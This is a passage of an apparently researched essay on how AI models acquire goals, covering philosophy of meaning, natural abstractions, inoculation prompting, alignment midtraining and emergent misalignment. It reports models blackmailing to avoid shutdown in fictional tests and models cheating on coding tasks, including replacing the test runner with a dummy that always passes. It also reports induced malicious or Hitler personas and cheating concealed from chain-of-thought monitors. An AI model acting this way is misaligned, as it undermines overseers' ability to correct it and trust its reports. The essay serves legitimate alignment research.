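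More examples would have helped, but no finite number settles what a word covers. The test objects came in eight pure colours and two shapes, making sixteen in all. Rewarding the yellow line establishes that one of them belongs to the category. Each of the other fifteen could be in or out, so 2¹⁵ = 32,768 categories fit the training data. Each further object the designers label halves that number, and they would have to label all sixteen to leave a single category. Outside a toy maze, nobody has labelled most of the objects a word covers.

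### Grue, quus and natural properties

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known version of this problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). A thing is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, or if it is blue and no one examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two claims imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that date.

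Goodman argued that whether a word seems artificial depends on which words one starts with. "Grue" seems artificial to us because its definition mentions a date. "Bleen" means blue if examined before that date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green as "grue if examined before the date, and bleen if not", and would find green artificial. The maze agents are a less fanciful example. People experience yellow as one simple colour, but the agent receives it as a combination of high red, high green and low blue values.

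Goodman's solution was that "green" is better entrenched than "grue" because people have used it in successful predictions many more times. This doesn't help with a maze agent, which has no history of using words. A language model has something like such a history, since its training text records which words people have used and how.

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) extends the problem from predictions to meanings. Suppose somebody has never added numbers as large as 57. Define "quus" as an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. Asked for 68 + 57, the person answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" they had always meant quus, so they should have answered 5. Every sum they had done before fits both readings. If they appeal to a further rule, such as counting out two heaps together, the sceptic can reinterpret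 "counting" in the same way.

Designers therefore cannot remove the ambiguity by stating the objective in words, because people have used those words in only finitely many cases. One natural answer to the sceptic is that the person was always disposed to say 125. Kripke objects that people are also disposed to make mistakes, so their dispositions cannot determine which answer is correct. This objection applies to the intended objective but not to a learned goal, which is only the outcome that best predicts what a system does, mistakes included. There may be no fact about whether the designers' "line" includes a dotted one until somebody asks them.

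David Lewis replied in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) that some candidate meanings are more eligible than others. Any collection of things has some property in common, if only membership of that collection, but only a small minority of properties are *natural*, meaning that things that share them are genuinely alike. On his view, a word means whichever property best combines fitting people's usage with being natural. Plus is more natural than quus, so people who say "plus" mean plus.

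If people and networks favoured the same natural properties, a few examples would be enough for one to learn the other's word. But Lewis's ranking of properties by naturalness is a fact about the world, while what a network favours depends on its inductive bias, so the two may not match. Human words do not always follow the ranking either. Ramanauskas and Şimşek note that people cannot distinguish pure yellow light from a mixture of red and green. The word "yellow" covers both, though they are physically different, because of how the human eye works.

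### The case for shared concepts

Wentworth (2021) turned a similar idea into a research programme in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*. Temperature, pressure and volume are enough to predict how a balloon full of gas will affect things some distance away, without knowing the position of every molecule. The hypothesis is that most of the world can be summarised this way, that these short summaries are the concepts people already use, and that a wide range of learning systems will arrive at them. If so, a network trained on data about the world would acquire roughly the human concept of a tree whether or not anyone taught it the word.

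One argument that a network's categories match human words comes from how children learn language. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) points out that babies pick up new words from a handful of examples. Three yes-or-no examples can distinguish at most eight possible meanings, so a child who learns "dog" from three examples must have ruled out nearly all other meanings beforehand.

Wentworth and Lorell also proved when one agent's concept is guaranteed to translate into another's. Alice and Bob observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and make the same predictions about them. Each explains what the parts have in common with a hidden variable. Alice's variable Λ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

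- Mediation: given Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is an example. Two distant regions of the gas share only their temperature, which a thermometer in either region can measure. Suppose Alice describes the gas by its temperature, and Bob uses another variable that also accounts for everything the regions share. Bob's variable must then contain the temperature, so Alice can be sure that her concept is a function of his, even if she knows nothing about how he thinks.

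The converse also holds. Bob might use X₁ or X₂ as his variable, and for Alice's concept to be a function of either, she must be able to recover it from each part alone, which is the redundancy condition. Only natural latents are guaranteed to be functions of Bob's variable, and this guarantee holds approximately when the conditions hold only approximately.

This answers Goodman's worry precisely, but the answer has limits. Alice and Bob must already agree on their predictions and on how to divide the world into parts, and some parts of the world have no natural latent. The theorem also shows only that Bob's variable contains Alice's concept, not that Bob uses it. Training puts even less pressure on a maze agent to use the concept, because the reward is for reaching a target rather than modelling the world.

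It is also unclear which human words refer to natural abstractions. A commenter on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* finds the idea more plausible for "trees" than for "justice", since human ideas of justice probably depend on social instincts with a long and accidental evolutionary history. Another describes how people have used different concepts to navigate the same ocean. Traditional Polynesian navigators track the position of a third, sometimes imaginary, island against the stars. Some anthropologists mistook this island for an emergency refuge, and the navigators had great trouble with Western maps.

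Wentworth replies that needs and values affect which abstractions a mind uses, but not which are available. People on a tropical island may have no concept of snow, but nobody has a concept that is almost but not quite snow. That would explain why snow is easy to point to. Words such as "helpful" and "harmless", which developers use in objectives, seem closer to "justice" than to "snow".

### Do networks converge?

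Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They compared 78 vision models and found that the more capable ones organised images more similarly. They then compared vision models with language models, using pictures with captions. For each picture, they listed the pictures the vision model placed nearest to it and the captions the language model placed nearest to its caption. The score was the average share of items the two lists had in common, matching each caption to its picture. Better language models had higher scores.

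The highest scores were only about 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether that indicates strong agreement. With lists of ten, a score of 0.16 would mean that two lists shared 1.6 items on average. Two unrelated models compared on 1,000 pictures would score about 0.01, so the agreement is above chance, but most of each list differs.

Huh and colleagues' study of colour is directly relevant to the yellow line. They derived one layout of colours from how colours occur together in images, and another from how language models had learned to use colour words. Both roughly matched the layout in human perception. A model that has only read about yellow may therefore place it closer to where people do than the maze agent did. Huh and colleagues attribute convergence partly to the number of tasks, because fewer ways of representing the world work for many tasks than for one. They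 expect less convergence from special-purpose systems, which can rely on shortcuts, and the maze agent had only one task.

Some of the apparent convergence came from a flaw in measurement. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can look more alike by chance. Wider layers raise some similarity scores even for unrelated networks, and deeper networks offer more pairs of layers from which researchers pick the best match. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the pairs of inputs and measuring how much similarity was left. After the correction, measures that compare the whole arrangement of the data largely stopped rising with network size. The networks still matched in which items they placed near each other, but not in how near they placed them.

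That correction may have gone too far. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *From Plato to Aristotle* that it can remove a real trend when researchers apply it to the best match over all layers. When they compared language models at a fixed depth, the trend kept its direction, so they consider overall convergence an open question. They also explain that the neighbour score collapses in larger collections of pictures because the ten nearest pictures are much closer together, which makes the test depend on finer distinctions. Two networks may well both place cats closer to dogs than to buses, but differ in which two cats they place closest together.

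Different networks' categories could also match one another without matching people's. *Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction* (2025) compared over 200 networks with macaques, children and adults on three matching tasks, and found that the networks' choices, like the monkeys', differed more from human ones as the tasks became more abstract. This is a reason to doubt that convergence on categories such as apples and dogs will extend to values.

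*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* offers a more modest alternative to Wentworth's view, in which concepts may converge only among learners with similar data, pressures and designs. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because they faced similar problems in the same water, but that shape also depends on having a backbone, and squid, which have no backbone, solved the problem differently. Image classifiers agree with people about ordinary photographs of apples, yet a barely visible change to the pixels can make one confidently label an apple as a toaster. In work the post describes, Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on each image at several resolutions at once. To make these classifiers mistake a cloud for a mountain, an attacker had to draw a dark outline and turn the white of the cloud into snow, changes that also make the image look more like a mountain to people. The data had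 not changed, so the human-like category depended on the design of the network.

An objective that relies on a learned category is open to the extremal form of Goodhart's law. A network's category of "apple" could match the human one in every photograph its developers check, but a system searching for the image that best fits that category could still produce something no person would recognise as an apple.

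### Concepts without words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the opposite premise, that people and machines conceptualise the world differently. They argue that each has concepts the other lacks, and that even the shared ones would probably differ on close inspection. They don't think larger models will remove these differences, because systems that outperform people are likely to have more concepts that people lack.

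The best evidence comes from chess. AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without human games or commentary, so its concepts did not come from human words. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted concepts that seemed to go beyond existing chess knowledge and showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated them. All four became better at solving such positions. AlphaZero apparently had categories that players had no words for but could learn.

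Evidence from language models is more mixed. *Asking without Telling* (2020) looked for categories in two early language networks, BERT and ELMo, without specifying them in advance. Some of the categories it found were familiar, such as whether a name referred to a person. The networks also distinguished large numbers from small ones, a distinction that is easy to describe in English but was missing from the linguists' standard labels for the task.

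Another approach is to teach a model a new word and then ask it what the word means. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added an invented word to Gemma, a small Google model, and trained only the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it in the network. In one case, the training examples paired requests for the kind of answer the new word described with one-sentence replies. Gemma learned to give such replies, and when the researchers asked it for synonyms of the word, its suggestions included "lack".

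When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", a phrase that looks like an error to a human reader, its average reply shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median reply of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym because both models treat it as a word for brevity, though it has that meaning in no human dialect.

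They also replaced the invented words with Gemma's longer descriptions of them. Across seven concepts, the words produced an average of 92% of the change in behaviour seen in the training examples, and the descriptions produced 83%. The gap was much wider for one concept, overusing "like", where the trained word produced the full change and Gemma's description of it produced only 32%.

"Lack" is weaker evidence for alien concepts than it first appears, because brevity is an ordinary human idea that the researchers chose, and only the label differed. The different label is still a practical problem, because a designer who writes a word in an objective assumes that the model connects it to the same things people do.

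An experiment by Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim tested whether a model's category of "good" matches the human one. They had Gemma score its own answers and taught it a new word for the kind it scored highly. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely *not* good in this sense, Gemma declined, citing the danger of hazardous ingredients. Gemma had often given refusals its lowest scores, so it was following its own standard, but few people would call a refusal a bad tiramisu recipe. The effect on the scores was modest, with answers to "extremely good" requests averaging 3.8 out of 5 and answers to "extremely not good" requests averaging 3.2.

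The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Wentworth does not claim that human languages already have a word for every natural abstraction. One commenter on his post notes that some ancient cultures had no concept of zero, and suggests that people may similarly lack concepts that a more capable AI has. AlphaZero's chess concepts could be natural abstractions that human players had not yet found. The two sides do disagree about whether a network's version of a *familiar* concept will match the human one closely enough to optimise. The toaster and green channel examples suggest that it often will not, at least for networks trained on images alone.

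### Evolution and selective breeding

An agent can only pursue an outcome it can detect or represent, which strengthens the analogy with evolution. Ancestral humans had no concept of genetic fitness, roughly success in passing on one's genes, so none of them could have wanted to maximise it. Selection worked instead through things brains could already respond to, such as food, sex and status. These correlated with fitness for most of human history, but the correlation weakened once people had contraception and cheap sugar.

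In the earlier model with two inputs, this corresponds to removing the intended feature. All the weight then goes to the proxy, and further training cannot change that.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue from the analogy with evolution, which selected for a single outcome over a very long time and produced creatures that mostly do not care about it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect gradient descent to be just as unreliable at producing systems that want what their developers reward.

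Critics reply that training resembles selective breeding more than natural selection. Developers choose the data and the scores, much as breeders choose which animals reproduce and in what surroundings, whereas nobody chose what natural selection would reward. On this view, the relevant test is whether dogs behave as breeders wanted, not whether they try to maximise their number of puppies, and most dogs are gentle with people.

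The breeding analogy better represents who sets the target, but breeding still relies on proxies because breeders select for what they can see. Breeders who favoured flat-faced dogs for their looks also produced dogs that struggle to breathe. A dog's genes contain no concept of what owners want, so breeding works through simpler traits such as low fear and an interest in human faces. Gradient descent is more precise than evolution or breeding because it calculates each change instead of waiting for a useful mutation. But that precision applies to the scores, even when they are flawed. The robot hand, for example, learned only to appear to grasp an object.

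More importantly, unlike ancestral humans and dogs, a language model already has concepts of helpfulness, honesty and even genetic fitness from pretraining, so later training can attach behaviour directly to the intended concept.

Hardly anyone today pursues genetic fitness, even though people now understand it, because selection shaped human desires long before anyone had the concept and has had almost no time to act since. A language model, in contrast, learns the relevant concepts before training shapes its goals.

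Having the concept early makes the intended goal learnable, but does not ensure that the model learns it. Pretraining also supplies concepts of flattery, sounding convincing and what examiners like, and a goal based on any of these can fit the same rewards. InstructGPT's training data almost certainly included enough information to show that shoplifting harms shopkeepers, but the model still explained how to shoplift.

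## Does describing a goal in the training text help a model acquire it?

Developers can try to direct a language model towards the right concept by naming it in the training text. Whether this works depends largely on where they put the words. A fine-tuning example usually consists of a prompt and a response, and training makes the response more probable given the prompt. The model therefore learns to produce the words in the response but not those in the prompt. If the training text is a document with no prompt, the model learns to produce all of it. Experiments since 2025 suggest that describing a trait in the prompt can stop a model from acquiring it, while describing it in the response or in a document without a prompt can help the model acquire it.

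### Naming a trait to keep a model from learning it

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) rewrote the answers to short mathematics questions in Spanish, all in capital letters. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, learned both habits from these examples and carried them over to ordinary chat requests. The team then trained the model on the same examples with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" in front of each one. When they removed the instruction for testing, the model answered in English, often in capitals. When the training instruction was about capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish and used almost no capitals.

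In inoculation prompting, a developer asks for an unwanted trait during training so that the model shows less of it once the request is gone. The method also works when different training examples show different traits. When half the answers were in Spanish and half in French, and only the Spanish ones came with an instruction to use Spanish, the model learned to answer in French.

Tan and colleagues tested whether any fixed text would have done the same, by tying whatever the model learned to that text. They fine-tuned models on code with security flaws, which tends to cause emergent misalignment, or bad behaviour in unrelated situations. A prompt describing the assistant as malicious and evil greatly reduced the misalignment, as did one stating that its code often had a subtle error. A placebo prompt with very similar wording that didn't mention the error did not have this effect, and neither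 did a meaningless string of characters.

The words therefore seem to work through what the model associates with them. To test this directly, the team trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer in capitals after "You are Alice" and in Spanish after "You are Bob". They then fine-tuned it on capitalised Spanish answers, with "You are Bob" in place of the instruction about Spanish. This worked about as well as the explicit instruction, although the name Bob has no ordinary connection with Spanish. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect than the explicit instruction about capitals, and the team could not explain the difference.

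O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried the same idea on a much larger scale. They added an invented token to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter model, then trained the model on about 300 million tokens of documents describing what the token meant. According to these documents, it marks a research setting where AIs may misbehave, though they behave well elsewhere. Finally, they fine-tuned the model on harmful financial, medical and sports advice, using prompts that placed the model in that setting.

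When tested without the token, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model trained with the same prompts but without the documents. The token gave protection only after the documents had explained what it meant. But the method did not work reliably on models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters, and ordinary inoculation prompting did at least as well.

### Why an expected answer teaches little

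Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. The gradient shows how large this effect could be. A language model learns by minimising −log p, where p is the probability it gives to the next token in the training text. It computes p from a score for each candidate token, called a logit. If z is the logit of the token that actually comes next, then

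∂(−log p) / ∂z = p − 1

Training therefore pushes that logit up with a strength of 1 − p. If the training answer begins with a Spanish word to which the model gives a probability of 0.01, the push is 0.99. If the instruction to speak Spanish has already raised the probability to 0.95, the push is only 0.05, about a twentieth as strong. The instruction doesn't make capitals more likely, so the pressure to learn capitals remains.

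*Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) derives the same expression for a method that uses no prompt. During training, researchers push the model towards sycophancy by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity, then remove the pattern afterwards. Adding the pattern shrinks the gradient, so the model can end up less sycophantic. Pushing the model away from sycophancy enlarges the gradient and can leave it more sycophantic.

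*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) extends the argument to whole responses and calls it "explaining away". Let π₀(y | x, C) be the probability that the starting model gives response y to request x in context C. The neutral context is C₀, and Cₛ is the same context with the instruction added. The instruction makes the response more likely by

A = log π₀(y | x, Cₛ) − log π₀(y | x, C₀)

Fine-tuning in the neutral context acts like a reward for each response. Apart from a scaling factor and a constant, that reward is

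log q(y | x) − log π₀(y | x, C₀)

where q is the probability of the response under the training signal. With the instruction in place, the implied reward is smaller by A. If the training data always contain the response, and the instruction raises its probability from 0.01 to 0.95, the reward falls from 4.61 to 0.05. The instruction has accounted for almost everything that the model would otherwise have had to learn.

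By the same reasoning, a prompt that makes good behaviour *more* surprising should strengthen the lesson. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports such a case. One prompt, which described an assistant that stops at nothing to achieve its goals, made the model behave worse when used on its own, but placing it before well-behaved responses in training reduced later misconduct by more.

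A rival explanation is that the prompt permits the bad behaviour. A model that cheats when asked to is still being obedient, so it does not learn to disobey. This was the original theory of a parallel project, according to a project member's comment under its announcement, which is also titled *Inoculation prompting*. The commenter had come to think that the prompt works by requesting worse behaviour than the training data contain, so fitting the data does not require strengthening the bad character.

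Later evidence also counts against permission as the main explanation. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, inoculated models without using words. They trained an adapter, a small detachable set of weights, to produce the unwanted trait. They attached it while a second adapter learned the task, then discarded it. The first adapter contained no permission, but it still kept the second from learning much of the trait.

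Adapters also worked in three cases where prompts worked poorly. One model could not write in a certain cipher on request, another refused to produce hate speech, and a third had no training in following instructions. These traits all have names, but naming them in the prompt did not make the models produce them. The training examples were therefore as surprising to the models as they would have been without the prompt, and the models learned from them.

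### What inoculation leaves behind

An inoculated model still trains on the unwanted trait with the prompt present, so it can learn to show the trait only when given that prompt. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, call this conditionalisation. They repeated and extended seven earlier experiments and found that conditionalisation probably accounts for part of inoculation prompting's success. In several of these experiments, an irrelevant prompt, such as a remark that honey never spoils, also suppressed traits the model had trained on.

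This is hard to reconcile with the failed placebo prompts, although the effect varied considerably. When Riché and Warncke repeated the experiment with Spanish and capitals on a weaker model, irrelevant prompts suppressed neither habit, but the inoculation prompt suppressed both, including the one they wanted to keep. Replacing the fixed prompt with many rephrasings brought back the wanted habit, along with some of the unwanted one. They concluded that inoculation is real but could not determine how much of the measured benefit it explains.

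In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) looked for prompts that bring back a suppressed trait. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on a mix of 3,000 harmless examples and 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. All 90 answers used a distinctive format. When a question used that format, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time.

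They then added an inoculation prompt about adopting an unexpected character when roleplaying. In nine of ten training runs, this suppressed the persona when the model was tested without a system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a conversation). When they put the inoculation prompt back, the model called itself Hitler nearly every time. An instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back at substantial rates. It shares most of its words with the inoculation prompt, and that seems to have mattered more than its opposite meaning.

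Even an innocent prompt can draw misaligned answers from an inoculated model. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code, using a prompt about a malicious assistant as the inoculation. The resulting models gave misaligned answers under the system prompt "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", but the original model did not. A developer who tests an inoculated model only under ordinary conditions could wrongly conclude that the unwanted trait is gone.

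Training a model on its own outputs reduces the problem. When GPT-4.1 trained on false trivia answers that it had written under an inoculation prompt, the same prompt later produced misaligned answers about 12% of the time, compared with about 22% when another model had written the false answers. This is roughly what we would expect from the gradient argument, because GPT-4.1 would have assigned higher probabilities to its own answers.

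### Words the model learns to produce

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes did serious harm in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues used these dilemmas to study how Claude's safety training generalises. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across three tests that gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

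The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptations much like those in the tests. This reduced the rate of misconduct only to 15%. They then used a system prompt describing an assistant with particular values, such as honesty and respect for rules, to write new responses, and deleted the prompt before training. In these responses the assistant still resisted the temptations, but was more likely to discuss the ethical reasons for doing so. Training on the best set reduced misconduct to about 3%.

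For inoculation prompting, Tan and colleagues also started with a system prompt that describes a trait, but they left it in the training examples, where it made the responses easy to predict. Kutasov and colleagues removed the prompt, so the model had to learn to give those responses without it.

Including the reasons also makes the examples less ambiguous. A refusal to blackmail someone is consistent with many goals, including "avoid anything that looks like this test", but adding an explanation of why blackmail is wrong rules some of them out, because the model is also trained to predict the explanation. This plausibly explains the drop from 15% to 3%, but the experiment does not isolate this effect, since the system prompt could have improved the responses in other ways.

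In the team's most efficient dataset, the assistant advised users who faced ethical dilemmas, rather than resisting temptation itself. Three million tokens of this advice improved the test results as much as 85 million tokens of the examples that resembled the tests, and the model also did better on a broader assessment of its conduct. As part of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of its constitution. Without that step, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time instead of about 1%.

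Anthropic also described the goal in training documents. Kutasov and colleagues suspected that in unfamiliar situations the model relied on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, much of it probably from science fiction. In one test, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers therefore generated text that discussed the constitution in the style of ordinary pretraining data, and added fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably. Training on a large set of both reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

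Kutasov and colleagues worried that a model might learn to recite the constitution perfectly but act on something else. They found some evidence against this, since models that recalled the constitution better also gave answers more consistent with it and blackmailed less. But these models were trained on different amounts and mixtures of text, so the correlation does not show that better recall causes better behaviour.

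They also found that, even after training, the models answered questions about what Claude thinks differently from questions about what "you" think, although the models were Claude. This was still true of Claude Opus 4.5. The documents had done more to teach the models what Claude values than to teach them to answer as Claude.

### When documents and examples disagree

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested how far documents can settle an ambiguity like the one in CoinRun. Midtraining is an extra stage of training on documents between pretraining and fine-tuning. The researchers invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading ships. They trained some models on documents about clerks who follow a charter, a set of rules for sharing work fairly, and others on documents about clerks who minimise cost. They then trained all the models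 on 8,192 examples in which the crew chosen under the charter was also the cheapest.

When the crew the charter called for was not the cheapest, the models mostly pursued the goal described in their documents. The largest model tested followed the charter 90% of the time when trained on documents about it, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time when trained on documents about costs. The examples were identical in both cases, so the descriptions determined which goal the models learned from them.

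The effect was fragile. The team replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases where the clerk went against the documents. The charter models then followed the charter only 13% of the time, despite 190 million tokens of documents about it, and the cost models chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time. As with the randomly placed coins in CoinRun, a few examples that separated the two goals had a large effect.

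In conversation, the models still showed about as much knowledge of the charter and support for it as before, so a developer who asked them about their goals would have noticed little change.

Documents were also a poor substitute for demonstrations of a rule. In another experiment, the charter had seven clauses, and the examples could be solved with only five of them. Training on documents about the charter raised compliance with the other two clauses from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The gain shrank when the documents described those two clauses without showing any clerk applying them. In a separate test with an invented programming language, fine-tuning on some of its rules made the models less likely to use the others, which had appeared only in documents.

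The effect also depends on the kind of training that follows. With ambiguous examples, supervised fine-tuning left a charter model 34 percentage points more likely to follow the charter than a model without the documents, compared with 8 points for reinforcement learning. When the team let the model reason before answering, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew.

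OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a similar loss in a model about the size of o4-mini. Researchers trained one copy on roughly 340 million tokens of stories and articles about AIs that behave well, and another on the same amount about AIs that behave badly. After further training on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, the copies still differed on questions similar to the documents. On more realistic tests they did not differ consistently, and the copy trained on documents about bad AIs sometimes behaved better.

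Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the benefits of their documents persisted through reinforcement learning. Their training environments targeted harmlessness, and so rewarded much the same conduct as the documents described, whereas OpenAI deliberately left out safety training. Anthropic's documents also described the character of the model itself, while OpenAI's described other AIs. Nobody has varied these two factors separately, but the results of Baines and colleagues make the difference in training a likely part of the explanation. A written goal seems to last better when later rewards support it.

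### Traits that only the grader reads about

A model can also acquire a broad trait that its training text doesn't describe. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI models towards fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They gave a language model a description of one trait and one subject area, and it wrote a realistic conversation to test that trait. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good response, which determined the reward. They did not first train the models on documents about the traits.

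These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the result with a model trained with the same amount of computing power on ordinary data alone. The model with the extra conversations did better on 44 of 53 other tests of alignment and benefit to users. Its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. After correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements and 3 of the declines were statistically significant.

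In a stricter experiment, all of the extra conversations were about health. The model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations, including tests of deception and of cheating on impossible programming tasks. On one of the programming tests, where a higher score means less cheating, its score rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

The model improved significantly on seven of ten representative tests when it was rewarded under the original criteria, but on none when the researchers kept the same conversations and rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions instead. The conversations alone therefore did not produce the gains. Only the grader read the criteria, so the model's training text did not name the traits. The rewards probably strengthened behaviour tied to concepts the model already had from pretraining.

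The traits also held up fairly well against later training. Fine-tuning the model to give bad medical advice lowered its score on a general misalignment test by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for another model. But the other model had not been trained with reinforcement learning, so the resistance might come from reinforcement learning in general.

### Emergent misalignment

The health experiment is the benign counterpart of emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on programming requests paired with insecure code. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not mention the flaws. Dubiński and colleagues recount that the trained models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. No training example described the assistant as malicious, but English speakers would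 readily call the resulting models malicious.

Two control experiments helped identify the cause. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned. Models trained on the same insecure code, but with users requesting it for a legitimate purpose such as teaching a security class, also showed no misalignment on the original tests. Betley and colleagues suggested that the legitimate purpose gave the model an explanation for the code that did not involve bad intentions. Tan and colleagues regard this as a form of inoculation, and it has the same weakness. When Dubiński and colleagues put test questions in a similar educational setting, GPT-4.1 models trained this way gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time.

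"Write insecure code" and "be malicious" fit the examples equally well, so it is not obvious why a model would learn the broader trait. According to Tan and colleagues, Turner and colleagues (2025) suggest that the broad solution is more stable. Jagadeesh and colleagues describe a related view, in which narrow training selects a harmful persona that then governs the model's behaviour in many areas.

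The earlier linear model shows how this could happen. Suppose one input represents a generally malicious character and has the value 3 in every conversation. Another represents malice confined to code and has the value 1 in programming tasks and 0 elsewhere. The training target is an output of 1, meaning bad behaviour, and all the training examples are programming tasks. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent again finds weights of 0.3 and 0.1. The general character then contributes 0.9 to the output in every conversation, including those that have nothing to do with code.

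The factor of 3 is an assumption, but a somewhat plausible one. Pretraining text contains many malicious characters but very few who are malicious only when writing software, so the general version may be much easier for the network to use.

The same model predicts what happens if developers mix in ordinary conversations with good answers. The only weights that fit all the training data are then 0 for the general character and 1 for the confined one, so the trained system should behave well in conversation and badly whenever something looks like code. Dubiński and colleagues found roughly this pattern in GPT-4o. Even when 90% of the training data was insecure code, mixing in helpful conversations kept misaligned answers below 0.4% on the ordinary questions. When a prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 25%, and it was still 22.3% when only a fifth of the data was insecure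 code.

The toy model does not capture the important fact that the format of a programming task brought out a broadly bad character and not just bad code, since the questions were still about topics such as wishes and historical figures.

There is some evidence that "malicious" is the right name for the trait. Tan and colleagues produced some emergent misalignment by training a model to express odd tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. The prompt about a malicious, evil assistant reduced it, as it had for insecure code, even though nothing in the training answers was harmful. But the name may not suit every model. When Riché and Warncke repeated the insecure code experiment on a weaker model, a prompt that asked for insecure code helped, but one that described general misalignment did not.

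All these models learned by imitating examples that someone else had chosen. Results from reinforcement learning are less consistent. Anthropic found broad misalignment in models that had learned to cheat in its production coding environments. The UK's AISI tried to reproduce this with openly available models. Yudelson and Ivanov report in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that AISI's models cheated reliably but only sometimes became broadly misaligned, at low rates that varied between runs.

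Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no broad misalignment after training two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, on coding tasks that allowed many kinds of cheating. Both models learned to cheat, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so. It also replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. Yet both models showed almost no misconduct when tested for sabotage, cooperation with malicious users and similar behavior, except on one test that Kimi had sometimes failed before the training. The models could become broadly misaligned, since supervised fine-tuning on bad examples made them so.

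The difference may arise because Anthropic and AISI first trained their models on documents that described the available cheats, whereas Yudelson and Ivanov let the models discover them. They suggest that such documents might lead a model to learn reward hacking as a single trait, perhaps one that belongs to a malicious character. If so, describing a bad behaviour in training text can help turn separate tricks into a broader disposition. AISI's uneven results show that documents are not enough by themselves. Yudelson and Ivanov also consider whether their tasks were too varied to encourage a single identity, or their training too weak.

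Another possible explanation is how surprising the training text is to the model. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own responses, which it usually finds fairly probable, while supervised fine-tuning can train it on text it would almost never write. Dubiński and colleagues found that misalignment after inoculation increased as the training text became less probable to the model. This would mean that reinforcement learning generally causes less misalignment, but it does not explain why Anthropic's models became so badly misaligned.

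Yudelson and Ivanov also tried the reverse of inoculation. They added prompts that forbade cheating in extreme terms while continuing to reward it, because they thought this might teach the models to defy instructions more generally. The models briefly cheated less, then returned to their old rate, with almost no change on the misalignment tests. In the transcripts the researchers read, the models never mentioned the prohibition. If the models had learned to ignore it, the prohibition would no longer have made cheating more surprising, and by the gradient argument, it would have had little effect on what they learned.

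## What happens to a goal that is penalised only where it shows?

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. In Yudelson and Ivanov's experiments, GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" there and then cheated. A model that does this names its goal in the third sense, by stating it, and training can then act on the statement. Developers can have a monitor, usually another language model, read the reasoning and flag problems. They can also let the grader read it and deduct points whenever the model mentions cheating. A model can avoid that penalty either by no longer cheating or by cheating without mentioning it.

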